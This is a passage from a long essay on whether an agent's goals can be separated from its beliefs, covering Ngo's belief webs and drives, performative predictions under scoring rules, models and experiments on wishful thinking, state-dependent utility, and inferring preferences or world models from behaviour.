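Ngo has two complaints about the way FixDT uses utility. Finding every fixed point requires the agent to solve for all its beliefs at once, and comparing the fixed points' utilities can go wrong when the agent already knows what it will do. For instance, an agent that is certain it will take $5 instead of $10 may accept "if I took the $10, I would get nothing", because it sees no chance that it will take the $10. It then takes the $5, which confirms its belief about what it would do.

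*Agents as webs of beliefs* replaces the search with a gradual process. Ngo pictures an agent's beliefs as a web in which each belief tends to be consistent with its neighbours, though not always with the rest. Someone who sees the front half of a cat come round a corner expects the back half next, without checking everything else she believes. A change to one belief spreads outwards as its neighbours adjust. Ngo wants to explain goals by the same process, and starts with a version in which a goal is just a belief that the agent holds at an artificially high credence.

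His example is a runner who has a race next month. Her credence that she will win is 0.36 if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't. She is 25% confident that she will train, so her credence in winning is

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

Suppose an agent's credence that she will train is self-fulfilling, and she gives herself a 0.36 chance of winning if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. She represents her goal by raising her credence in winning to 0.28. If she keeps her beliefs about the effects of training, she can make this consistent only by raising her credence in training to 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. Because that credence is self-fulfilling, her goal has made her more likely to train.

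Ngo finds two faults with this. If she wants to win and has no reason not to train, she should train for certain. If she sets her credence in winning above 0.36, training can't make it accurate, so she has to change something else. With a credence of 0.5, for example, she would have to believe that training helps more than it does, or that she has a good chance without it.

He calls the 75% an artefact of how likely she initially thought she was to train. That isn't quite right, because the target of 0.28 leads to 75% whatever her initial credence in training was. His description does fit the planner that assumes success. If the runner supposed that she had won, her credence that she had trained would also be 0.75 (0.09/0.12), but it would be 0.9 if she had initially thought she was as likely to train as not.

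His solution is to let the credence in winning vary. A *drive* pulls it upwards, while *anchors*, the pull of the evidence, hold other credences in place. The runner's past results anchor her belief that training gives her a 0.36 chance of winning. Nothing anchors her belief that she will train, since it will be accurate whatever it is. When the drive raises her credence in winning, her beliefs can most easily stay consistent if her credence in training also rises, possibly all the way to 1.

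A strong drive would still distort her other beliefs a little, and could leave her with a comforting view of her chances. Suppose that evidence resists this distortion as a spring resists stretching, so that the distortion is proportional to the strength of the drive.

| Strength of the drive | Credence that she will train | Credence that she will win if she trains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
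| 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.361 |

The weakest drive has the same effect on her training as the strongest, though it may take longer, and it barely affects her other beliefs. Ngo therefore defines a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence. He credits the idea to Davidad, who called it "nilpotent preferences". Davidad first described it as shrinking the gap between an agent's preferences and its beliefs towards zero. He later suggested that the agent might not need a separate distribution for its preferences, only a direction in which to push its beliefs.

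This works for the runner because any credence in training is accurate, but it can fail for the robot with the S-shaped response. Suppose the robot's credence starts at 0, and at each step the robot corrects it to the actual chance while a drive adds 0.05. The credence rises to about 0.06 and stays there, so the motor hardly ever turns on. A drive of 0.1 would eventually take the credence close to 1. Weakening the drives removes wishful thinking but also makes a bad fixed point harder to escape.

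Ngo acknowledges that a belief web might get stuck in this way, since it cannot jump to the best fixed point. He tentatively suggests that it could explore hypothetical situations without letting its current beliefs interfere. He also suspects that belief webs follow evidential decision theory by default, which would make them treat signs of a good outcome like causes of it. If one of the twins who think alike had a drive to believe that she would do well, the drive would pull her towards acting nicely, because that would be evidence that her sister would act nicely too.

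### Whether drives are values under another name

The runner had only one drive, so she never had to weigh winning against anything else. Suppose another drive pulls up her credence that she will be well rested at the end of the month. Her credence in being rested is 0.5 if she trains and 0.9 if she doesn't. Let w be the strength of the drive to win and r the strength of the drive to rest. Each small increase in her credence in training raises her credence in winning by 0.32 times as much and lowers her credence in being rested by 0.4 times as much. If both drives are weak, the total pull towards training is

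0.32w − 0.4r

This is exactly the difference in expected utility between training and not training for someone who values winning at w and being rested at r. If w is 2 and r is 1, the pull is 0.24 and she trains, but if both are 1, it is −0.08 and she doesn't. Halving both drives doesn't change her decision, but halving only the drive to win can. That is why Ngo says the drives must weaken in proportion if we want to define a utility function from the choices an agent makes in the limit.

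So drives play the same role as utilities, at least in this simple case. Two runners with the same evidence about training can have different drives, so that one trains while the other rests. Their credences will then differ too, since one expects to train and the other doesn't, but this difference results from what they want, so it can't explain what they want. Ngo's model may still be a better account of how a mind turns values into acts. It doesn't require the agent to compare all its options, and it can explain why someone who has decided that an act is best may fail to do it, because habits, old fears and her picture of herself also affect what she expects to do.

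Ngo also claims that goals differ from other beliefs only by degree. He guesses that evolution gave humans drives that act on simple beliefs, such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". Someone's belief that she will finish her dissertation soon counts as a goal because her confidence in it depends on those drives. Since drives affect every other belief a little, there is no sharp boundary between goals and pure beliefs.

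One difficulty is that drives can also change beliefs about side effects. Once the runner expects to train, she expects sore legs. Her credence in sore legs is as sensitive to her drive to win as her credence in training is, but sore legs are not her goal. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, written under Ngo's mentorship, has a similar problem. It defines an agent's goals as events that her model of herself makes likely, but only if she acts to make them happen. If "acts to make them happen" means only that her actions cause them, sore legs are a goal. If it means that she acts for the sake of them, the definition assumes we already know her goals.

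To exclude sore legs, we have to ask whether a drive acts on that belief directly or only through other beliefs. But this brings back the distinction between what the runner wants and what she expects to result. The difference of degree also disappears in the limit Ngo uses to define rationality. As the drives weaken, they stop affecting beliefs fixed by evidence but can still fully determine self-fulfilling ones. His claim is more plausible for people, whose hopes do affect their estimates of their chances.

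### Goals as models of the world

*On Goal-Models* (2026), another of Ngo's essays, suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. This lets us ask how far apart the two models are and whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world but usually depend on a few simple features, and goal-models as local but deep. For example, an architect may know in detail how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without knowing how to score every other building or what chance of one cathedral she would trade for another.

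This description fits someone who is already close to her goal and can keep correcting her course, like a rocket locked on to a target. It fits less well when she is far from her goal. Ngo's example is a school student who wants to run a large company and has to choose between careers that might lead there. She needs to compare plans that may fail in different ways, which is what utilities are for.

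Ngo suggests that choices like hers may come from a further control process, in which people try to maintain an identity such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". In *Agents as webs of beliefs*, he gives the example of a former alcoholic who celebrates each milestone of sobriety and builds his life story around it. His belief that he is sober helps to keep him sober. But he could instead have come to see himself as someone who always relapses, and that belief might have led him to relapse. When a reader of *On Goal-Models* asked why some self-fulfilling prophecies are preferable to others, one reply was that the preferable ones fit better with earlier identities, and ultimately with whatever the brain rewarded in the past. This explanation relies on reward, which is not a prediction.

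A goal and a belief can have the same format and still be different kinds of state. Anscombe's shopper and detective could have identical lists, but the lists would still differ in direction of fit. A goal-model and a world-model differ in the same way, however similar their contents.

### When accuracy becomes a goal

FixDT requires an agent's credences to be accurate and uses its utilities to choose among those that are. An agent that cares only about accuracy may behave differently. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied such agents in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). A prediction is *performative* if making it affects what happens.

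Suppose an economist publishes a probability p of a recession. Her employer penalises her by the *Brier loss*, which is (1 − p)² if there is a recession and p² if there isn't. If her forecast has no effect on the economy, this penalty encourages honesty. When the chance of a recession is 0.4, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.24, and every other forecast has a higher one. A forecast of 0, for instance, has an expected loss of 0.4.

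Now suppose that gloomy forecasts make people spend less, so that publishing p makes the chance of a recession 0.2 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

| Published forecast | Chance of a recession | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

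The economist gets the best expected score by publishing 0, even though she knows that the chance of a recession will then be 0.2. At a forecast of 0.4, her penalty would be 0.36 if a recession occurred and 0.16 if it didn't. Lowering that forecast slightly would barely change her expected score if the chance of a recession stayed at 0.4, but it also makes a recession less likely, which improves her score. She has acquired a preference for avoiding recessions, though she may not care about unemployment or growth.

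For Bob at the edge of the chasm, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is zero if he is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fall. If he cared only about accuracy, he would want to be certain, but he would not care whether he succeeded or fell.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there are only two possible outcomes and a forecast has limited influence on them, we can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to accurate as we like. They also prove that this is not possible in general with more than two outcomes.

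The economist could also ignore her influence when deciding what to publish. If she started with a forecast of 0, saw that the chance was 0.2 and published that instead, the chance would rise to 0.3. Publishing 0.3 would raise it to 0.35, and her forecasts would keep rising towards 0.4. She would be using the same scoring rule and evidence as before, but would no longer be choosing forecasts for their effect on the economy.

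## Preferences about one's own beliefs

The economist cared about her forecast because her employer scored it, but people often care about their beliefs without being paid to. Suppose Nadia is waiting for a biopsy result, and her evidence supports a credence of 0.5 that the lump is harmless. She may want her credence to be accurate simply because she would rather know the truth. She may also want it to be high, because hope makes the week easier. And if she tends to skip appointments when she feels safe, she may want whatever credence will get her to the clinic, which would have only instrumental value for her.

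The standard theory can count Nadia's state of mind as part of an outcome, so it can represent her caring about her beliefs in all these ways. But it normally takes her credences as given and uses her utilities only to choose acts. If what she wants can also change her credences, then they are not independent of her utilities.

### Scoring credences by accuracy

*Epistemic utility theory* applies to credences the rules for choosing acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* explains, it replaces acts with the states of belief someone might adopt, and ordinary utility with a measure of those states' purely epistemic value. One such measure is the Brier loss, which we can add up over several propositions.

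Suppose someone about to roll a die has a credence of 0.4 that it will land on six and 0.2 that it will land on an even number. These credences break the laws of probability, because six is an even number. We can compare her losses with those of someone whose credence in each is 0.3.

| How the die lands | Loss with 0.4 and 0.2 | Loss with 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two or four | 0.80 | 0.58 |
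| An odd number | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The second pair is more accurate however the die lands. By the rule of *dominance*, nobody should choose an option when another is better in every possible state, so nobody should have the first pair of credences. Bruno de Finetti proved that, on this measure, for every unlawful set of credences there is a lawful set that is more accurate in every possible state, and that no set of credences has this advantage over a lawful set.

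A similar argument supports the standard rule for updating. If she starts with a credence of 1/6 in each number and learns that the die landed on one or two, she should give each of these 1/2. Her expected loss on the two propositions, calculated from her original credences, is then 0.5, compared with 0.56 if she chose 1/3 and 2/3.

Jaynes derived the laws of probability without mentioning any goal, whereas these arguments start from the goal of accuracy. That gives values a very limited role in belief, because two people who both aim at accuracy have to obey the same laws, whatever else they want. The laws also don't replace evidence. For a roll of an ordinary die, credences of 0.3 in a six and 0.3 in an even number obey the laws, but they are absurd because they leave no chance of a two or a four.

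Pursuing accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. Greaves imagines that Emily can see a child in front of her, while ten more children wait in a summerhouse and read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Denying what she sees gives her an inaccuracy score of 1, but she can then predict the other ten perfectly. If she believes her eyes, the best she can do for each of the others is a credence of 1/2, which adds 0.25 each and 2.5 in total. Someone who treated accuracy as an end to promote would therefore deny that the child was there. Most of us think that Emily should believe her eyes, so the reason to follow evidence can't just be that doing so makes our beliefs more accurate overall.

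### Looking forward and dreading

Economists have mostly studied the comfort that beliefs bring. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) trace the idea to the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who held that people care about the future only because thinking about it affects how they feel now. In work published in 2001, they modelled anxiety, suspense and hope as feelings that depend on beliefs about the future. George Loewenstein used anticipation to explain why someone might get an unpleasant experience over with early, to shorten the dread, or put off a pleasant one, to savour the wait.

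If anticipation affects a person's happiness, accurate beliefs are not always the best ones for her to have. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) define a person's optimal beliefs as those that maximise her average happiness over her life, including the pleasure of anticipation. Optimism adds to that pleasure but leads to worse decisions. There are also limits to what she can believe. For example, she can overestimate her chance of winning the lottery only if she has bought a ticket.

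They argue that a little optimism usually does more good than harm. Near the best decision, a small change hardly affects the result, so the loss from a small error grows roughly with its square, while the pleasure grows in proportion to the error. Suppose a baker overestimates her chance of a busy Saturday, and enjoys each percentage point she adds as much as an extra £1. Baking the wrong number of loaves as a result costs her £0.10 times the square of the points added.

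| Points of optimism | Pleasure | Cost of baking too much | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £0.10 | £0.90 |
| 5 | £5 | £2.50 | £2.50 |
| 10 | £10 | £10 | £0 |
| 20 | £20 | £40 | −£20 |

She does best with five points of optimism. This argument shows that the best amount of optimism is more than zero, but it can still be large. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* considers an agent that can reach a target through effort or luck. If the agent values optimism and can choose its beliefs, it will be certain that luck alone will get it to the target. It therefore makes no effort and does worse on average.

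Optimism can also make people disagree when they have the same information. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. At the price that balances supply and demand, 78% of investors put this chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are wrong about the chance, and the second, despite its low estimate, is just as hopeful about its own bet as the first.

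In a survey of research on beliefs that people want to hold, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole separated models in which people value beliefs for their own sake from models in which beliefs help them act, for instance by overcoming a lack of self-control. Suppose a student has a 0.6 chance of passing an exam if she revises tonight and no chance otherwise. Passing is worth 10 to her and revising costs 4, so in the morning she wants to revise, because the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In the evening, however, she counts future benefits at only half their value, so the expected benefit falls to 3, which is less than the cost, and she doesn't revise. If she thought her chance was 0.9, the benefit would be 4.5 and she would revise. The exaggerated belief would serve the aims she had in the morning, even if she took no pleasure in it.

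### Trading comfort against evidence

The baker's optimism costs her money because it affects her decisions. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, add a cost of changing the belief itself. Their agent has a prior p over the possible states s, makes an observation o, and adopts the credences q that maximise

U(q) + α × Σ q(s) ln p(o|s) − λ × KL(q‖p)

U(q) is how much the agent likes having the credences q. The middle term rewards credences that explain the observation, with weight α. The last term penalises moving away from the prior, with weight λ. If the agent has no preference about what it believes, and α and λ are both 1, it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

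If both weights are 1, the last two terms amount to a single penalty for departing from the credences given by Bayes' rule. For Nadia, the rule gives a credence of 0.5 that the lump is harmless. Suppose certainty that it is harmless is worth 1 to her, and any lower credence is worth proportionally less.

| Nadia's credence that the lump is harmless | Comfort | Cost of departing from 0.5 | Comfort minus cost |
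|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Her best credence is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. More generally, let b(s) be the credence that Bayes' rule recommends and u(s) what certainty of s would be worth to her. Whenever α and λ are equal,

q(s) ∝ b(s) × exp(u(s)/λ)

This is the same exponential weighting that determined the cyclist's probability of taking each route, applied here to beliefs about the world.

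The model treats wishful thinking and stubbornness separately. Suppose someone has no wish to believe or disbelieve a rumour, starts with a credence of 0.5, and finds evidence that is four times as likely if the rumour is true. Bayes' rule takes her to 0.8, but if λ is 2 and α is 1, she moves only to 0.67. As λ grows without limit, evidence stops changing an agent's beliefs. The agent believes whatever pleases it most as λ approaches zero.

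Hyland and Albarracin ran simulations in which two agents had the same prior and saw the same evidence but wanted to believe opposite things. Their final beliefs were far apart when α and λ were low, and closer together as either weight rose. In another simulation, an agent chose between two pieces of evidence to look at. One supported the belief it liked but would require a large change of mind, and the other opposed that belief but would require only a small change. The agent chose the supporting evidence when λ was low and the opposing evidence when λ was high.

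Hyland and Albarracin see such biases as adaptations to the real drawbacks of changing one's mind, such as losing friends who share the old belief. They cite a study in which American partisans greatly overestimated how badly their own side would react if they disagreed with it. But they have not yet tested their model on people, and α, λ and the agent's feelings can be adjusted to fit a wide range of behavior.

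Caplin and Leahy had derived the same exponential formula from a similar trade-off, and used it to explain procrastination. Suppose someone can do a chore now at a cost of 1, or wait until tomorrow, when it will cost 0.5 if she is free and 2 if she is busy. The two are equally likely, so waiting costs 1.25 on average and she should act now. But if her cost of distortion is the same as Nadia's, she will be 82% confident that she will be free and expect waiting to cost only 0.77, so she waits. Caplin and Leahy point out that she chooses exactly as someone with accurate beliefs and different utilities would.

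Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, derived the formula without assuming that people choose their beliefs. He showed that a person's interests must work like evidence, given a few assumptions about how interests can affect beliefs. An optimist reasons as if nature had picked the state of the world to please her. Mayraz uses this to explain why harsher punishments may not deter crime. Suppose a thief has a 0.5 chance of being caught, the punishment is worth −1 to him, and he is as wishful as Nadia. He puts the chance at 0.27. Doubling the punishment lowers his estimate to 0.12, so the punishment he expects falls from 0.27 to 0.24.

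### An experiment with electric shocks

Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to be more realistic when mistakes harm them more. Mayraz predicts that higher stakes will reduce the bias only if they lead people to gather better information. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants that bear on this disagreement.

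Participants saw a pattern on a screen and earned a bonus for correctly saying which of two types it was. In the first experiment, if the pattern was of one type, the participant had a one in three chance of a mild electric shock during the eight seconds after answering. The answer did not affect the chance of a shock, so participants had every reason to be as accurate as they could. Engelmann and colleagues varied which type was dangerous and measured wishful thinking by how much more accurate people were about safe patterns than about dangerous ones. In the next three experiments, participants risked losing money instead.

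In all four experiments, people were significantly worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, and the difference was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for accuracy by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments this did not reduce wishful thinking, although people took longer to answer. In the fourth, participants could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who used the time to become more accurate. This is what Mayraz predicted. His theory also implies that people should be more biased when they have more to lose, but larger losses had no significant effect.

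The fifth experiment, with 600 participants, described the same kind of payoff as either a loss or a gain. Wishful thinking appeared again for losses but not for gains, where people were somewhat pessimistic. This may explain why earlier experiments, which mostly offered prizes, gave mixed results. In one of these, Mayraz found that people forecast higher prices for an asset when they stood to gain from a high price than when they stood to gain from a low one. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate his finding in 2022 and found the opposite tendency. The evidence on people's beliefs about themselves is also mixed. *Motivated mislearning* (2024) reports signs that people count welcome news about their intelligence twice when it comes from overlapping sources, but no significant tendency to become too confident about their own test scores.

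### Wishful compared with what

We can't tell whether Nadia is a wishful thinker from her credence of 0.73 alone. Her evidence may support 0.5, and hope for good news may have raised her credence. Her evidence may support 0.73, and her feelings may have had no effect. Or her evidence may support 0.88, but she is so afraid of disappointment that she would rather expect the worst. In the model, this means that certainty of good news is worth −1 to her. To work out how much her wishes have changed her credence, we need to know what it would have been without them.

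Each of these theories supplies that missing credence. Brunnermeier and Parker use the true probabilities both to define a bias and to judge which beliefs make someone happiest. Caplin and Leahy use the opinion of an unbiased expert, but only as the baseline for measuring the penalty for distorting a belief. They add that the baseline could just as well be the prevailing orthodoxy, which may be false. Mayraz uses "indifference beliefs", which a person would have if she did not care which state was actual. These could also be inaccurate, since someone with no stake in a question can still reason badly about it. So we need one standard to measure how much Nadia's wishes have changed her credence, and another to judge whether the change made it less accurate.

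It can also be hard to decide what counts as evidence. Melnikoff and Strohminger argue that people who appear to update wishfully may be following Bayes' rule. Borghi and Shankar explain in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* that, on this proposal, feeling better or worse than expected is a hidden signal that people update on. If Nadia feels unexpectedly calm after seeing her doctor, she may have picked up something in the doctor's manner. Her calm would then be a reason for optimism, and an experimenter who left it out would mistake her inference for wishful thinking.

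None of these theories merges belief with value. Nadia's credence depends on what she wants, but it is calculated from two separate things, the credence her evidence supports and the value she places on comfort. It is less clear which credence is hers. She would report 0.73 and act on it, and on Brunnermeier and Parker's account she would not know that it was biased. In one of Caplin and Leahy's examples, a wishful trader knows what an objective trader believes and still believes something else. It is harder to see how Nadia could do this, since admitting that 0.73 is just a comfort seems to be a reason to give it up.

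### Keeping goals out of predictions

People might do better to resist letting their wishes affect their beliefs, even if they can't help it. On one view, someone making a plan should first predict what could happen as neutrally as she can, including the outcomes she dreads. Then she should decide only what she has to decide now, and trust her future self to make later decisions with better information. If she lets her wishes influence the prediction, the easiest way to avoid thinking about a bad outcome is to treat it as unlikely, which leaves her unprepared when it happens. Planners can make a similar mistake with other people, by deciding the outcome in advance and manoeuvring everyone into the roles it requires. Colleagues treated this way tend to contribute little and sometimes rebel. The evidence for this view is informal and comes mostly from people observing themselves and others.

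Suppose a bride is planning an outdoor wedding and the chance of rain is 0.3. Hiring a tent costs £100, and rain without a tent would cost her £500. Going without a tent therefore costs £150 on average, so she should hire one. But if she is as wishful as Nadia, her credence in rain falls to 0.14. She then expects going without to cost only £68, so she doesn't hire the tent and is £50 worse off on average.

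Brunnermeier and Parker could reply that she has left out the pleasure of looking forward to a sunny day, and that she has been too optimistic. If she had lowered her credence only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.27, she would still have hired the tent. A slight bias can change her decision only if the two options have similar expected costs. Had the true chance of rain been 0.21, for instance, going without the tent would have cost her only £5 more on average. They also doubt that evolution would eliminate optimists, since people who take risks do better in some environments, and happier people tend to be healthier.

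This is a good reply to the claim that any bias is harmful, but it relies on two assumptions. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people know what each act would lead to in each state, and misjudge only how likely the states are. A bride who can't bear to picture rain may never find out that she could hire a tent, or that the tents sell out by June. Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that something in her mind keeps her optimism at a level that benefits her, which it could do only by responding to the real chance of rain. In their model, optimism improves her life only through her feelings, since any change it makes to her decisions is for the worse. This differs from the cases of the student who needed confidence to start revising and Bob, whose confidence helps him cross the chasm.

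The bride can also have much of the pleasure without the bias. An accurate forecast still leaves her 70% confident of sunshine, which she can look forward to after hiring the tent.

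## What evidence could separate an agent's values from its beliefs

The account of Nadia's wishful thinking assumed that she had a credence of 0.73 and, separately, a liking for good news. If no evidence could show that the two are separate, the division between her beliefs and her values might be just a convenient way of describing her. An observer could start with her choices, then see how they change when she gets new information or a new goal, and then look inside her brain.

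### What bets reveal about beliefs

Economists usually infer people's beliefs from their bets. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a case in which this fails. A man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may or may not recover within a year, and his wife would get more out of money if he did. Suppose that a pound would then be worth twice as much to her, and that her credence in his recovery is 1/3. Her expected utility is 1/3 × 2 from a bet that pays £1 if he recovers and 2/3 × 1 from a bet that pays £1 if he doesn't, so she is indifferent between them. An observer who assumed that a pound was worth the same to her either way would conclude that her credence was 1/2.

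Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. It is the same exchange that rescaled the umbrella table, so watching her make more bets of this kind doesn't help. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it until someone found a better approach. His axioms don't imply that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that this assumption has no implications for behaviour. In 1987, the statistician Herman Rubin derived expected utility from much weaker axioms than Savage's, and found that even these did not separate an agent's utility from her prior.

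Sometimes the bets at least show that something is wrong. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He considers the two outcomes equally likely. If she lives, £x will have a utility of x for him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and £x will have a utility of √x. He can bet on her death or on an event that has a 1/10 chance and can happen only if she lives.

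| Prize | Value of a bet on her death | Value of a bet on the 1/10 event |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 1/10 × 100 = 10 |
| £9 | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/10 × 9 = 0.9 |

He bets as if her death were the less likely event when the prize is £100, and the more likely one when the prize is £9. This violates one of Savage's axioms. The paralysed man's wife violates none of them, so the observer can't detect a problem from her bets.

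Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank propose a test with the same limitation in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*. Their test checks whether an outcome that is halfway in value between two others when someone bets on one event is still halfway when she bets on another. Mr Smith fails because his halfway point between £0 and £100 is £50 if his wife lives and £25 if she dies. The paralysed man's wife passes because hers is £50 either way.

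Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed the simplest remedy, which is to ask her what she would prefer if the chances were different. Suppose she says that if her husband had an even chance of recovery, she would be indifferent between £1 if he recovered and £2 if he didn't. A pound must then be worth twice as much to her if he recovers, and we can infer from her actual bets that her credence in his recovery is 1/3. But she can't make this choice, because nobody can give her husband an even chance. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences like this one in addition to choices. Other economists have tried to rely on choices alone, but the data they need are hard to get.

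| What the observer needs | Drawback |
|---|---|
| What she does to make his recovery more likely | The outcome must still be open, and she must be able to affect it |
| Her bets when the prizes are enormous | The experiment is very expensive unless the bets are hypothetical |
| Her choices after many independent signals | It can't deal with an event that happens only once, such as his recovery |

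Many economists believe that an agent's values can be separated from its beliefs only if the agent can influence the outcome. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) disputes this, and so does Tsakas, who adds a second question. Suppose a woman's husband is eligible for a trial of a new drug, and she knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took.

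| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| He recovers | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| He doesn't recover | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Her bets show the proportions within each row. For example, she is indifferent between £1 if he recovers on the drug and £2 if he recovers on the placebo. Both bets pay only if he recovers, so the extra value of money in that case affects them equally, and she must think the first outcome twice as likely as the second. If he doesn't recover, the proportions are reversed. She knows that each column adds up to 1/2, and only the table above fits all these constraints. Her credence that he will recover on the placebo is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, the same as it would have been without a trial.

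The method fails if the drug has side effects that matter to her, or if she thinks it makes no difference to her husband's recovery. The observer also has to assume, rather than infer from her bets, that she believes the chance of getting the drug is 50%. This is much safer than assuming that she values money equally whether or not he can walk.

### When the agent may be irrational

The wife maximises expected utility, but an observer may not know how rational someone is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider such an observer in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and how the person's environment works, so further observation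 can't teach him anything.

Suppose the person is Rosa, who walks to a café every morning and buys a coffee. She may want coffee and be good at getting what she wants. But her behaviour also fits these descriptions:

- She cares about nothing, and her planner produces this routine whatever her reward function is.
- She gets a reward for each step she takes, just for taking that step, and never looks further ahead.
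- She hates each of these steps more than any alternative, and always does what she hates most.

For any reward function, there is a planner that produces an agent's behaviour from it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that an assistant who knows only what the agent does can't safely help her. Whatever the assistant does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake according to some reward function.

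Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these descriptions by picking the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them both. A program that produces the simplest pair fitting Rosa's behaviour needs only a few more lines to work out her policy, and a few more to turn the policy into any of the three descriptions above. Each of these descriptions is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. We can also describe Rosa as hating coffee and being exactly as bad at avoiding it as she otherwise seems good at getting it. This only requires putting a minus sign in front of her reward function and another in front of her planner.

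Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description most people would accept is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. Such a description has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not favour the accepted description over its reverse, because the two are about equally simple.

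One reply is to examine how the shortest program works instead of how its output is labeled. A short program that predicts Rosa may well calculate what she will do from what she wants and what she thinks will get it. The description in which she cares about nothing would then contain the same calculation inside her planner. This reply requires evidence about how her mind works, because her policy already includes everything she says. When she says she wants coffee, we learn what she wants only by assuming that she usually tells the truth about it.

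People often agree about what someone wants and where she has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement must depend on shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people have not learned these assumptions from observation. They hope a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

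### New evidence and new goals

Watching how someone learns may not be enough to separate her values from her beliefs. Suppose that the original walker and the superstitious one care only about a walk next Saturday, and have spent a year taking practice walks that don't matter to them. It rained on 60% of the walks they took with an umbrella and 60% of those they took without one. The original walker expects a 60% chance of rain on Saturday either way. The superstitious walker may have updated her credences correctly after every practice walk, yet still think that rain on Saturday is more likely if she leaves her umbrella at home. The exchange of probability and utility distorts only her expectations about things she cares about, and she didn't care about the weather on the practice walks. To rule out the superstitious walker, we have to assume that the person we are watching expects the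 days that matter to her to be like the days that don't, which is probably true of most people but not of wishful thinkers.

A new goal gives stronger evidence. Suppose that on Saturday both walkers want only to photograph the rain. The original walker thinks her umbrella makes no difference to her chances, but the superstitious walker leaves hers at home. This difference in behaviour reveals their different beliefs, provided we know that both have adopted the new goal and kept their old beliefs.

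In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to work out what an artificial agent has learned about its environment. They show that if an agent can pursue many different goals on request, we can estimate from its choices the probability that each act leads from one state to another. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times. Before it starts, we tell it to press the left button if it will aim for at most six openings, and the right button if it will aim for more. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, a competent robot presses the right button, because the probability of more than six openings is 0.65. If we raise the threshold to seven, it presses the left button, because the probability of at most seven openings is 0.62. We can estimate roughly how likely the door is to open from the threshold at which the robot switches buttons.

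The agent doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose it achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If an act leads to some state with probability P, our estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth if n is 101, and within 0.02 if n is 1,001. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as it could, but the estimate is still within 0.07 if n is 1,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next act can behave optimally without its choices placing any limit on these probabilities.

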